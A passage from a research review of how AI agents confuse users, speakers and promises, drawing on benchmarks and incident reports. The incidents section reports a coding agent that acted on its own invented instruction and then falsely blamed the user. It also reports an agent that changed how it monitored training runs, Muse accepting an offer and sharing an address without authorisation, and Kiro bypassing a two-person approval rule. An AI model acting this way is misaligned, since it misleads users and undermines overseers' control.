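| Transformation | Round costs to the nearest whole number | 69% → 47% | 67% → 7% | 20% → 7% |
| Procedural | Count each patient once, even when the question asks for every occurrence | 44% → 41% | 64% → 50% | 67% → 7% |
| All | | 60% → 41% | 71% → 33% | 57% → 6% |

Sanitising nearly solved the problem in Slack, where the habit existed only as text. In the hospital stores, the sanitiser cleaned up the text but did not change the saved code, so the code could still round costs after the sentence that asked for rounding was deleted. Procedural habits were the hardest to remove because they shaped the whole program, so there was no single line to delete.

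In eICU, 98% of the failures before sanitising were confident wrong answers, which users would rarely have noticed. In MIMIC-III, which has a more complicated database, 41% of failures produced no answer at all, which users could see.

As with the login stress test, the rates don't show how common the problem is in practice, because the researchers designed each instruction to cause an error in a related task. Every run also used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is now several generations old. Newer agents mostly ignored other people's logins in ordinary retrieval, but they may not do as well with a rounding rule, which has no username to suggest that it belongs to someone else. The experiment needs repeating on current models and with more than one earlier user, since several people's habits might conflict or reinforce each other.

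### Separate stores or labelled notes

Giving each user a separate store prevents the search from retrieving Ben's note when the agent is working for Chloe, however badly the note is written. Separation did not reduce task completion in AppWorld, where DeepSeek completed 46 to 48 of 60 tasks with only the current user's notes, 43 to 47 with the shared store and 46 with no notes. But because DeepSeek did about as well without notes, AppWorld is a weak test of whether separation hurts performance.

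Keeping each person's facts separate causes more problems when a task involves somebody else. Deng and Sinchaisri tried a filter that kept only facts about the person the user was writing to. It removed every wrong-person result, but when the user needed a fact about a third person, it kept the right one only 2.0% of the time. A softer rule selected the person named Alex whom the user most likely meant, based on who was in the conversation, who had links to those people and who had come up recently. It kept the right fact for 98.5% of third-person requests and cut wrong-person results in the main test from 12.1% to 3.2%.

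The same trade-off appears when whole agents are separate. Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026), in *PiSAs*, wrote 265 workplace scenarios, such as planning a patient's discharge from hospital, in which several colleagues each hold some of the facts. Labels hidden from the agents record whether each fact should affect the decision and who may know it. The researchers compared one agent that could read everything with teams in which each person's agent held only that person's facts and had to ask for the rest. These are the results for Claude Fable 5.1:

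| Arrangement | Inappropriate facts passed on | Restricted facts that reached the wrong person | Needed facts found | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent for everyone | 40.3% | 100% by definition | 98.7% | 83.3% |
| Separate agents and a coordinator | 18.1% | 13.0% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| Separate agents that ask each other | 11.4% | 10.2% | 67.5% | 71.1% |

The study ran each scenario three times and counted a leak if any run leaked, so single-run leak rates would be lower. Separation reduced leaks largely because the agents shared less of everything, including necessary facts. Across eight models and all three arrangements, at least 79.6% of runs either leaked something or missed a necessary fact.

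Giving separate agents shared memory as well as private memory undid much of the protection. In a team of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, the proportion of needed facts found rose by 14 to 25 percentage points, depending on how strongly the prompt stressed privacy. But the proportion of restricted facts that reached the wrong person rose from 15–28% to 36–50%. Fewer leaks occurred in messages between agents, and more occurred through the shared memory.

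Many of the leaks in *PiSAs* happened because the agent included private details it should have left out, not because it mixed people up. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed on only 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, but 36% of private details attached to a necessary fact, such as the medical appointment that explains why a colleague is busy at ten. Labeling each fact with its owner's name wouldn't help, because the agent can attribute the appointment to the right person and still disclose it.

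Owner labels keep every note available and rely on the model to choose the right one. When the memory contained only the user's own logins, agents that read sentences naming the owner completed 3 to 5 fewer of 35 tasks than agents with no memory. They also looked up a password they already had in 14 to 26 runs, compared with 8 or 9 runs for plain records. Sentences without the name led to about as many look-ups, so the sentence format seems to cause the extra look-ups, rather than the name. A plain record that began with the owner's name kept look-ups down to 10 but was slightly less effective at preventing misuse, with 2 to 7 misuses in 35 runs.

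A label also has to be correct and unique. Deng and Sinchaisri put ten public conversations into one store, where some speakers shared a first name. For 54% of questions about those speakers, the prompt included a fact from a namesake's conversation. Filtering by name reduced this only to 30%, because it can't separate two people who are both stored as "john". A customer number in each note, or in each line of a commitment ledger, would avoid this problem. The number should come from the login system, not the chat. In So and colleagues' tests, an unverified statement of authorisation was enough to make DeepSeek act in a clearly labelled stranger's account in 9 of 10 runs, and Sonnet in 8 of 10.

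Some notes need to name both the person who gave the information and the person it concerns. If Chloe reports that Ben has agreed to collect her parcel, the note comes from Chloe but concerns Ben. *SpeakerMem-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that stores these two names in separate fields. On the group-chat questions, the system scored 47.9% with DeepSeek-V4 Flash, 3.3 points above BM25, but 42.7% with GPT-5.6 Luna, 3.5 points below BM25. The system differs from BM25 in many other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of the labels, but they give little reason to expect that better labels alone will fix group memory.

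The shop's own tools can provide a further check. So and colleagues repeated their retrieval test in a simulated online shop with 53 customers, where the agent must authenticate the customer before it can act. Another customer's record was among the five retrieved notes in 86 of 115 tasks, but the agent accessed another customer's data in just one task. It also did so once when it had no memory. The check resembles the one that required clinicians to enter a patient's details before placing an order, but software can enforce it every time. For a shop whose customers rarely need facts about each other, separate memory stores are the obvious starting point, with customer numbers on the notes in case one ends up in the wrong store.

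### Adding more users

Nearly all of this evidence shows that mix-ups happen, not how they grow. Only one of the studies compared groups of different sizes:

| Study | What the researchers varied | Did they vary the number of users? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| So and colleagues | Wording, search method, number of notes | No, the shared store always held 99 |
| Yang, Li and colleagues | Type of habit, kind of memory, sanitising | No, always one earlier user and one later one |
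| Yang, Lai and colleagues | Memory system, type of question | No |
| Deng and Sinchaisri | Search method, identity rules, updating | No |
| Gupta and colleagues | Arrangement of agents, memory, model, privacy instructions | No |
| Zheng and colleagues | Memory system, model | No |
| Muses-Bench | Model, conflicts between users, group size | Yes, from 2 to 20 in one task |

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Muses-Bench, which tested 26 models on three tasks: deciding which of several people's instructions to follow, guarding information that only some users may see, and arranging a meeting. The strongest models did well on instructions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3 out of 100 for choosing the right ones and 93.4 for carrying them out.

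Many models faced a trade-off between keeping secrets from unauthorised users and giving authorised users what they asked for. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 on the first but only 60.4 on the second, while GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, scored 98.1 and 92.9. Some models also became less careful as the conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, a decline that a test with only one request for the secret would have missed.

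Scheduling meetings was the hardest task. The agent had to collect everyone's availability, ask for any missing information and find a time that suited all the required attendees. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 80.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 69.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 68.5%. When Yang, Zhu and colleagues increased the group size from 2 to 20 people, success rates fell substantially and the agents needed more turns.

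That is the most direct evidence that agents do worse with more users, but it isn't clear how much of the decline comes from mixing users up. Meetings with more people are also harder for anyone to arrange. If each person is independently free for 80% of the possible times, two people share 64% of those times, ten share 11% and twenty share about 1%. The success score also doesn't record why a run failed. In one failed run, Llama-3-70B announced that everybody had agreed on Wednesday at 10:30, although one participant had just said he could only do 11:00 or 14:00. The model ignored his answer, but there is no sign that it confused it with somebody else's.

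A separate comparison changed only who the agent talked to, replacing the participants with one organiser who knew all their calendars. Four models succeeded in 50 to 71% of cases with several speakers and in 77 to 94% with one organiser, with gains of 15 to 32 points. Yang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that keeping track of separate people is the main difficulty. That may be right, but an organiser who answers straight from the calendars is also easier to deal with than several simulated people who haggle. The quality of the simulation matters too, since using a weaker model to play the participants lowered success by 3 to 28 points.

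The presence of other users had mixed effects on secrecy. When the researchers removed every speaker except the one under test, Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score rose from 78 to 90, while GPT-5.2's fell from 100 to 68. All four models served authorised users better when no other users were present. Adding users may therefore make one agent leak private information and another refuse too often. Researchers could measure how much mis-binding contributes by repeating the organiser comparison at each group size and recording whether each impossible meeting time came from a missing answer or from another person's calendar.

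## Agents that hold several tasks and promises

An assistant can lose track of its commitments even when it serves only one customer. It may owe that customer a discount, a phone call on Thursday and a spare button while following several dozen of the shop's rules. Researchers have often varied how many instructions or items a model handles at once. Tests of promises that fall due later are more realistic, but they keep the number of promises fixed.

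### Many instructions at once

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models by asking them to write a business report that included every word on a list. Each word was a separate instruction, and the lists ran from 10 to 500 words. The best model included 68% of the words on the 500-word list. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to at least 150 words and then declined, while GPT-4.1 declined steadily from the start. The weakest models got much worse after only a few dozen words and levelled off at 7 to 15%.

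Most errors were omissions. Models sometimes wrote a variant instead, such as "accountable" for "accountability", but with 500 words Llama 4 Scout left words out 35 times as often as it altered them. Swaps couldn't happen because every word belonged in the same report. Models were more likely to miss words near the end of the list. This bias was strongest at 150 to 200 words and mostly faded with longer lists, when models missed words from all parts of the list.

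Newer models do far better. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a company blog post from May 2026, reports that current models could include all 500 words when the test was repeated. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro started to leave words out on lists of about 750, and missed nearly half on lists of 2,000. Some failures were new. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its output allowance on reasoning and produced little or no report, and GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway with a message that the task was impractical.

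Following 99% of 5,000 instructions still means missing about 50 of them. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, measured how often models follow every rule. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, which set such things as the number of paragraphs, the closing sentence, and words to include or avoid. This table gives the share of essays that met all the rules:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
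| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

With 120 rules or more, no essay met them all. Some decline is inevitable as rules are added. But suppose Sonnet 5 had followed each of 40 rules as reliably as it followed each of 10, with independent errors. Then 0.94⁴, or about 78%, of its essays would have met all 40 rules, when in fact only 24% did. Each rule therefore seems to have become less reliable as the list grew. For an assistant with 50 promises, this means that multiplying reliabilities measured one promise at a time could give much too optimistic a result. (The comparison is rough, because the essays had a fixed length range and longer lists required the model to fit in more words.)

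With 160 rules, moving the rules from the system prompt, where an operator puts standing instructions, to the user's message changed the compliance rate by up to 9 percentage points. The move helped two models and hurt two others, so an operator would have to test it on its own model.

### Many items in one request

*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested 16 models on requests that contained between 2 and 2,000 items and required a total, such as the number of positive film reviews. The tests used only items that every model had handled correctly when given them one at a time. The success rate fell slightly up to about 100 items, fell noticeably above 200, and was below 20% at 2,000. The number of items affected the success rate more than the length of the text did.

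Chen and colleagues describe this as a collapse, but they counted an answer as correct only if the total was exactly right. If a model classified each item correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, it would get every item right 90% of the time with 100 items, 82% with 200 and 14% with 2,000. The observed curve has roughly this shape, so it doesn't by itself show that models handled each item less well as the load grew. Errors can also cancel out in a total, and some failures at high loads were answers in an unusable format. Many swaps can't be identified from the results either, because a model that calls a positive review negative may have misread the review or used another review's label.

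Eliav's second experiment is closer to a shop's customer list. It used an invented reference book that lists the attributes of thousands of star systems, guilds and creatures, many of them similar. Models read part of the book and answered questions such as what a particular system's star is called. With 1,097 entities, all five models got 98 to 100% right. With 8,779, Gemini 3.5 Flash got 93 to 100% and Claude Sonnet 5 got 67 to 87%, depending on how the book was formatted. The larger load is hundreds of times the two dozen pairs at which recall in many small models had fallen halfway to chance.

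The text grew along with the number of entities, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two caused the decline. In the format with headings and bullet points, three quarters of Sonnet 5's errors at the highest load were omissions, in which it replied that it didn't have enough information. The rest were wrong guesses, which may have included swaps. None of the models' 5,760 answers to questions about facts missing from the book contained an invented fact.

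An assistant also has to switch between tasks. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026) defines interference as the accuracy a model loses when the earlier conversation was about a different task instead of the same one. Previous research had found significant losses in text-only conversations, and the 2026 experiments found that switching between text and images reduces accuracy much more in one direction than in the other. These experiments measure the loss after a switch, but an assistant may also have to return to the first task later and remember where it left off.

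### A simulated week of errands

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts the board game Virtual Week into a text simulation that takes AI agents through seven days in 80 steps. At each step, the agent reads a short scene, chooses an everyday activity, and decides whether any of its outstanding tasks is due. Some tasks have a set time, such as taking medicine at 21:00, and others depend on an event, such as booking an appointment when a slot opens.

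The score covers 81 tasks, and the action menus also contain 74 lures, which are actions the agent shouldn't take. Seven tasks carry over from one day to another. Fifteen depend on information that the agent sees only if it checks a source such as its email. During the week, the script cancels two tasks, reschedules six and overrides three.

Liu and Gabriel score the agents with set-F1, which penalises both missed tasks and unnecessary actions:

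set-F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

*TP* is the number of tasks the agent carries out when they are due, *FP* the number of actions it takes that aren't due, and *FN* the number of due tasks it doesn't carry out at the right step. An agent that carried out 50 of 81 tasks on time and took 20 actions that weren't due would score 100/(100 + 20 + 31), or 66%.

GPT-5.4 scored 79.1%, the highest score in the study, when the agent could choose to turn on a regular reminder to check its sources. This was the best of the eight set-ups, with an average of 65.1% across eight models, compared with 60.0% without any aid. The paper's abstract gives 65.1% as the score of a GPT-5.4 agent, but the results tables show that it is the average for all eight models.

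Automatic reminders every 30 minutes lowered the average to 57.8%. Agents caught slightly more of the rescheduled and overridden tasks, but the eight models' total unnecessary actions rose from 199 to 489. Tasks that depended on sources other than the clock were the hardest, and no set-up got more than 16.7% of them right. An assistant may remember Amara's refund but never find out that it is due if her coat's arrival is recorded only in a warehouse log.

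PM-Bench mainly measures omissions and bad timing. All the tasks belong to one person, so the agent can't do something for the wrong person. Every agent faced the same week of 81 tasks, so the scores don't show whether 20 tasks would have been much easier. The test also needs to be repeated with newer models.

### Who may cancel a promise

Suppose Amara's brother tells the assistant that she no longer needs her refund. The shop owes the refund to Amara, so the assistant should check with her before cancelling it. Wei and colleagues call the right to release an agent from a promise *standing*. The creditor has standing, and so does anyone the creditor or the operator's policy authorises. Even the creditor's manager needs this authorisation.

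The researchers tested this in 1,440 scripted workplace chats. In one scenario, the assistant promises Alice that it will book a room once a meeting's agenda is final. Somebody then cancels, hints that the room isn't needed, or reports that Alice has cancelled, and later the agenda becomes final. The researchers varied who spoke, what they said, how much unrelated chat followed, and whether the assistant had a policy on who may cancel. Each chat follows only one promise, so the experiment doesn't test whether holding more promises leads to more mistakes.

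The table gives the results without a policy, for the three quarters of the chats that the researchers didn't use to tune the experiment. The middle column covers direct cancellations and hints from a colleague or a bot.

| Model | Acted after the creditor cancelled | Dropped the promise, without asking, for someone who couldn't cancel it | Dropped the promise when nobody had cancelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
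| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 18% | 8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 39% | 19% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 61% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 8% | 58% | 36% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 64% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 28% | 17% |

The smaller models often lost track of a valid cancellation. Qwen3.5-9B would acknowledge that Alice no longer needed the room and then book it a few turns later. The larger Qwen model and GPT-6.1 Sol remembered cancellations but accepted them from the wrong people. When a colleague cancelled directly, the two models dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of chats, respectively. GPT-6.1 Sol's average in the table is much lower because the model usually checked with the creditor after a colleague's hint or a message from a bot.

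The last column is a baseline for forgetting, and forgetting explains most of Llama's errors. The baseline is imperfect because one type of request left out the text the assistant had to post, and some models reasonably asked for it. A longer delay had no consistent effect across models. Llama dropped promises much more often after 20 unrelated steps than after one, but Gemma dropped them less often after 20.

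A one-paragraph policy fixed much of the larger models' problem. Under it, only the person who made a request, or someone they named, could cancel it, and the assistant was to check any other cancellation with the person who made the request. Dropped promises of the kind in the middle column fell to 21% for Qwen3.8-27B and 1% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Unlike the figures in that column, these include cancellations by the creditor's manager. The smaller models still often carried out promises after a valid cancellation. For GPT-6 Luna, this rose from 21% to 49% of chats, counting cancellations by the creditor or someone the creditor had named.

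The models had the same difficulty when someone tried to revive a cancelled promise. If Alice cancelled and a colleague then told the assistant to go ahead, five of the six models obeyed in at least 67% of chats that had no policy. GPT-6.1 Sol obeyed in 8%. With several promises open, the assistant would also have to work out which one a message like "don't bother" referred to, and this experiment did not measure how often it would choose the wrong one.

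### Two other ways to count a broken commitment

*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents NCP-Bench, in which a model narrates an interactive story based on a film while a simulated player tries to disrupt the plot. The model's commitments are the rules of the story, such as that the hero stays undercover until someone exposes him. The model breaks a commitment by letting something happen that the rule forbids or by putting events in the wrong order. Contradicting an established fact and ignoring what the player does count as two separate kinds of error.

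A story ends at the first error of any kind. With GPT-5.2, the best of six models, 42 of 100 stories were still running after 20 turns. Factual contradictions were more common than broken commitments in every model, occurring in 40 to 68% of stories compared with 24 to 54%. When the player was cooperative rather than difficult, GPT-4o-mini broke commitments in 9% of stories instead of 26%, but it still contradicted facts in 56%.

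*NeuroState-Bench* (Jia, 2026) uses side questions to check whether a model has kept track of a task. In one of the 144 tasks, a dispatcher must choose a courier who meets two conditions, despite a later note that recommends someone else. The side questions ask which conditions still apply and who meets them. A wrong answer counts as a broken commitment even if the model's final choice is correct. One small model picked the right courier but got all three side questions wrong.

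Jia tested 32 combinations of model and supporting software, and 31 of them ranked differently on this measure than on task success. But the automatic marking was too strict. Two people checked a sample of 96 answers that the program had marked wrong, and found that 45 were right and 15 were unclear. The unclear answers were concentrated in tasks about binding, which are the most relevant here.

Neither benchmark isolates the effect of load. The harder tasks in NeuroState-Bench contain more similar alternatives, but they also have longer delays and more contradictions.

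### Keeping a ledger

A commitment ledger should help an agent remember its promises by listing what it owes, to whom, on what condition, and whether each promise still stands. In PM-Bench, letting agents keep a to-do list raised the average score only from 60.0% to 62.8%, but it cut unnecessary actions by a third, from 199 to 134. The list helped six of the eight models and hurt the two that had done best without it.

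The list didn't help with tasks that carried over to a later day, although written notes ought to be most useful for those. Across the eight models, agents did 21 of 56 such tasks on time with the list and 25 without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more structured system. Each entry records a goal, any condition for acting on it, whether it recurs, and links to the messages it came from. Before acting, the system rereads those messages and decides whether to act, look for more information or wait. It removes a one-off entry once the agent has acted on it or somebody cancels it. In one example, a user cancelled a scheduled call to an insurance desk. This system dropped the call, while one of the ordinary memory systems proposed it again.

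On PM-Bench, the system raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 52% to 76%. Some of this gain may have come from the feedback the system received after each simulated day on which of its decisions had been right. GPT-4o's score rose from 48% to 70% without this feedback. A rival system that only sent well-timed reminders raised GPT-4o's score to 69%, so the detailed entries may not have mattered much for that model.

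Bei and colleagues also tested their system with parts removed. Discarding all pending entries at each new event lowered the scores of the two Claude models they tested by only about 2 points. Reading the most recent messages instead of the ones linked to each entry lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 8 points and more than doubled its rate of unnecessary actions. Rereading the original request therefore seems to have helped Haiku more than keeping the list did.

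Wei and colleagues gave assistants a ledger as well. The assistant could add promises and change their status, and the software showed it the ledger after every message. The table gives the share of chats that the assistant handled correctly, which includes telling the creditor when someone else had validly cancelled the promise:

| Model | Neither | Policy only | Ledger only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
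| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 44% | 33% | 48% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 36% | 59% | 35% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 35% | 27% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 49% | 43% | 83% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35% | 63% | 39% | 73% |

With the ledger, models rarely carried out promises after a valid cancellation. When given no policy, Qwen3.5-9B made this error in 67% of chats without the ledger and 6% with it. Gemma's rate fell from 53% to 4%. But overall accuracy barely improved for most models (third column), because the ledger made a different error more common.

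### Errors that a ledger leaves

A ledger can contain a wrong entry. In 42 to 85% of the relevant chats, assistants without a policy recorded a cancellation by someone who had no right to cancel, and then acted on the record. Beyond ordinary forgetting, Gemma wrongly dropped promises in 55% of chats with a ledger, compared with 11% without one. With the policy, GPT-6 Luna recorded no such cancellations, and Qwen3.8-27B recorded them in 1% of cases, but Llama still did in 68%. A shop could reduce this risk by having its software reject any cancellation that doesn't come from the creditor's own account or an authorised person.

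An assistant may also ignore a correct entry. Llama recorded valid cancellations in 97% of chats but still carried out the cancelled promise in 24%. The software showed it the ledger each time, so it didn't need to look anything up. An assistant that has to open the ledger itself could also fail to do so, and agents often failed to check their sources in PM-Bench, which suggests that this would be common. Ordinary software can avoid both problems by checking a promise's status immediately before each refund or booking and blocking the action if the promise has ended.

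The experiment also doesn't show whether an assistant would record the right promise, because the researchers wrote the first entry themselves. With only one relevant promise in the ledger, the assistant also had little opportunity to update the wrong row. In a shop with 50 open promises, it might mark Chloe's delivery as cancelled when Amara gives up her refund. The ledger would still look orderly, and by following it the assistant would break its promise to Chloe.

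Improving an agent's memory can also make it more likely to ignore what somebody has just said. In NCP-Bench, a memory system that summarises earlier events reduced GPT-4o-mini's broken commitments from 26% to 4% of stories, but the share in which it ignored the player's action rose from 13% to 38%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the summaries lost details of what the player had done. The scoring may explain part of the increase, because a story ends at its first error, so one that avoids a broken commitment has more chances to fail in another way. The share with factual contradictions hardly changed, from 60% to 59%.

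A ledger can't help an agent keep a promise that it has no means of keeping. Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder to pay rent. With no tools and no description of their limits, four small open-weight models made an impossible promise or falsely claimed to have acted in 45.9% of responses, compared with 4.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Telling the small models what they couldn't do cut their failures nearly in half when they had no way to help. It made no difference when they had a scheduler, because they often just didn't use it. If the assistant writes "remind Ben on Thursday" in its ledger but never schedules the reminder, it will still break the promise.

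Long ledgers may also bring back the original problem, because an assistant that reads all 50 entries at once still has to pick out Chloe's. Software that selects entries by customer number could show it only the two or three that concern her, so a ledger may help more by reducing what the model has to read than by improving what it remembers. Testing this would require comparing the full and filtered ledgers at several loads, and counting missed promises separately from those kept for the wrong customer.

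## Reports from deployed assistants

Deployed assistants have shown people a stranger's billing details, written a spouse's medical history into a patient's notes and carried out instructions that nobody gave. But almost no public reports show a model using the wrong record when it had the right one available, and in the best-documented case the model did not cause the mix-up.

### The 2023 ChatGPT data exposure

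In March 2023, some people using ChatGPT could see titles from another user's chat history. Some paying subscribers could also see another subscriber's name, email address, payment address, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of a credit card. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces both problems to a bug in an open-source library.

OpenAI's servers kept user information in a cache, a fast store that saves them from querying the main database every time. They reached it through a shared pool of connections. If Amara and Ben were both subscribers, the bug would have worked like this:

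1. A server asks the cache for Amara's details.
2. Something cancels the request before the server collects the reply.
3. The connection goes back to the pool with Amara's details still in it.
4. A request for Ben's details uses the same connection and collects Amara's.

Usually the leftover data was of the wrong type, and Ben would have got an error message. It got through only when it was the type his request expected. Chloe's 15% discount similarly looks valid because it would have been right for another customer.

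A server change at 1 a.m. on 20 March caused a spike in cancelled requests. Over the next nine hours, the bug may have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of active subscribers. OpenAI believes that very few people's details reached somebody else, because the other person had to open a misdirected email or a particular account page. The risk grew with the number of cancelled requests, not with the number of people a model had to tell apart, so a better model would have made no difference. OpenAI patched the library and added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it.

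### Medical scribes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, who used a commercial scribe in their daily work. Five described drafts that contained somebody else's history. In one type of error, the scribe recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. Another occurred when a nurse came in to discuss a chemotherapy order for a different patient, and the scribe included that discussion in the draft.

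A scribe can make such an error when software turns the speech into text and labels the speakers, or when a language model writes the note from that transcript. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains that the first stage can keep the words but assign them to the wrong speaker, which may turn a relative's illness into the patient's. The language model is the source of the transplant error only if the transcript correctly attributed the spouse's words. Somebody would have to compare the recording, the transcript and the note to find out which stage failed.

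In the chemotherapy case, the transcript would have needed to label the speakers correctly and show which patient the doctor and nurse were talking about. A shop's note of what Chloe said about Ben likewise needs both names.

Some errors that look like mix-ups between patients seem to be invented or placeholder text instead. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy London man in his twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening. An AI summary in his records listed type 2 diabetes, likely heart disease and several drugs with their doses, as if it came from an older patient's file. But the summary also gave the address of a "Health Hospital" in "Health City", which suggests the text was invented or a placeholder. The health service called it human error because a member of staff had spotted the mistake but accidentally saved the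 uncorrected version.

Other cases are impossible to classify. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* covers a warning from the patient watchdog Healthwatch England. In one example, a scribe wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned. The drug might have come from another consultation, or the scribe might have made it up.

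Official bodies have mostly counted other kinds of error. Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests of 20 AI scribes on simulated consultations. Twelve recorded the wrong drug and nine invented information, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), but these figures don't show whether any of the wrong information came from another patient. Bird & Bird's *AI Scribes in the NHS* (2026) reports that England's health safety investigator opened a formal investigation of scribes in hospitals on 6 August 2026.

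### Coding agents that followed their own instructions

In January 2026, the programmer Gareth Dwyer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to preview an article and list its five worst errors. As Dwyer (2026) recounts in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, the agent found five typos. It then wrote itself a message saying that the typos were intentional and that it should deploy the article, and published the draft with the errors in it. When Dwyer asked what had happened, the agent replied that Dwyer had written the message.

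A model can attribute an instruction to the wrong speaker because a conversation reaches it as one long text, with markers that show whose turn it is. The model should stop at the end of its own turn. If it continues with something that looks like a user's message, and the surrounding software doesn't catch this, the model may go on to treat its own words as the user's.

Dwyer at first blamed the software around the model. Dwyer's follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), mentions similar complaints about other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website, so a bug in Claude Code alone probably can't explain them all. Some users noticed the problem mainly when a conversation approached the maximum context length. A longer context may make the mistake more likely, but long sessions also give an agent more chances to make it.

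In a post on the forum LessWrong, Young describes the same behaviour in two versions of Anthropic's Opus model. While monitoring training runs on its own, Claude Code wrote itself messages that began with "Human:" and acted on them. Some were instructions to change how it monitored the runs, which it followed.

The clearest diagnosis comes from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In May 2026, a user reported that the agent had acted on a message the user had never sent, "I choose B", written in Chinese. In the forum thread, *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, Cursor's staff confirmed two bugs. The first was purely a software fault. The editor sometimes sent the model a false notice that its last reply had been interrupted, so the model carried on working. The second produced the fake user message and involved both the model and the editor. The model copied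 the labels that mark a user's message into its own output, and the editor didn't neutralise them.

These cases come closest to showing mis-binding by a model in everyday use. But the agents confused only two speakers, themselves and the user, so the reports don't show what happens as the number of customers or promises grows.

### Agents that act for clients

No customer-service agent in the incidents described here gave one client's refund or discount to another. In the closest case, Dwyer briefly mentions that a coding agent once deployed to the wrong project. Dwyer quickly reversed the deployment, and gives no details that would show whether the agent confused two projects or misread an instruction.

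Agents have also caused trouble for clients without mixing up entities. *Muse Said He Was Home*, a Chatbots Behaving Badly blog post, describes how the technology reviewer Matt Robb let Meta's agent Muse answer messages about a keyboard he was selling. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse accepted an offer, sent the buyer Robb's address and told him that Robb was at home. Muse had the right seller, keyboard and address, but Robb says he hadn't authorised it to accept the offer or decide when to give out his address.

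Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. Published examples include deleting branches of a code repository and uploading an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning that the model took initiative the user hadn't intended, rather than to confusion about who owned what.

An agent can also act on another person's permissions because of how it was set up. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. The agent bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve such changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

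The table sorts the incidents by cause. "Possible" means that the public account doesn't rule it out.

| Incident | Software outside the model | Memory or retrieval | Mis-binding by the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT showed others' billing details | Confirmed | No | No |
| Cursor's false "interrupted" message | Confirmed | No | No |
| Cursor's agent acted on a fake user message | Confirmed in part | No | Likely in part |
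| Claude Code published a draft on its own instruction | Possible | No sign | Likely in part |
| Coding agent deployed to the wrong project | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Kiro used an engineer's access | Likely | No sign | No sign |
| Scribe gave a patient a spouse's transplant | Possible | No sign | Possible |
| Scribe included another patient's chemotherapy order | Possible | No sign | Possible |

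No incident in the table has been confirmed as a memory fault or as mis-binding by the model alone. This doesn't show that such errors are rare, because they may be harder to confirm than software bugs, which engineers can find in the code and announce as fixed. When a model picks the wrong customer, the only evidence may be an answer that looks plausible.

### Households, care settings and shared cars

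Many assistants operate as if they had one user, even when several people talk to them. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of what happens when other people become involved and identified 118 risks.

One of these risks is that a shared assistant links one person's history to another. The review cites four studies in which this led to wrong personalisation in homes, care settings or shared vehicles. For example, a smart-home assistant might set the heating to one person's preference when somebody else asks. In spoken conversations, assistants could also mistake a nearby or similar-sounding speaker for the main user. The other speaker might then change a request in progress or obtain information meant for the user.

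These mix-ups happen partly because the usual chat format has a single "user" role for everyone. If Amara and Ben share a kitchen assistant and the software doesn't record who is speaking, both appear as the same user. If the assistant then applies Ben's preferences to Amara, the cause is the missing speaker labels rather than confusion between two labelled people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also attributes the problem partly to training, since most language models learn from conversations with one person, which don't train them to track who may see what.

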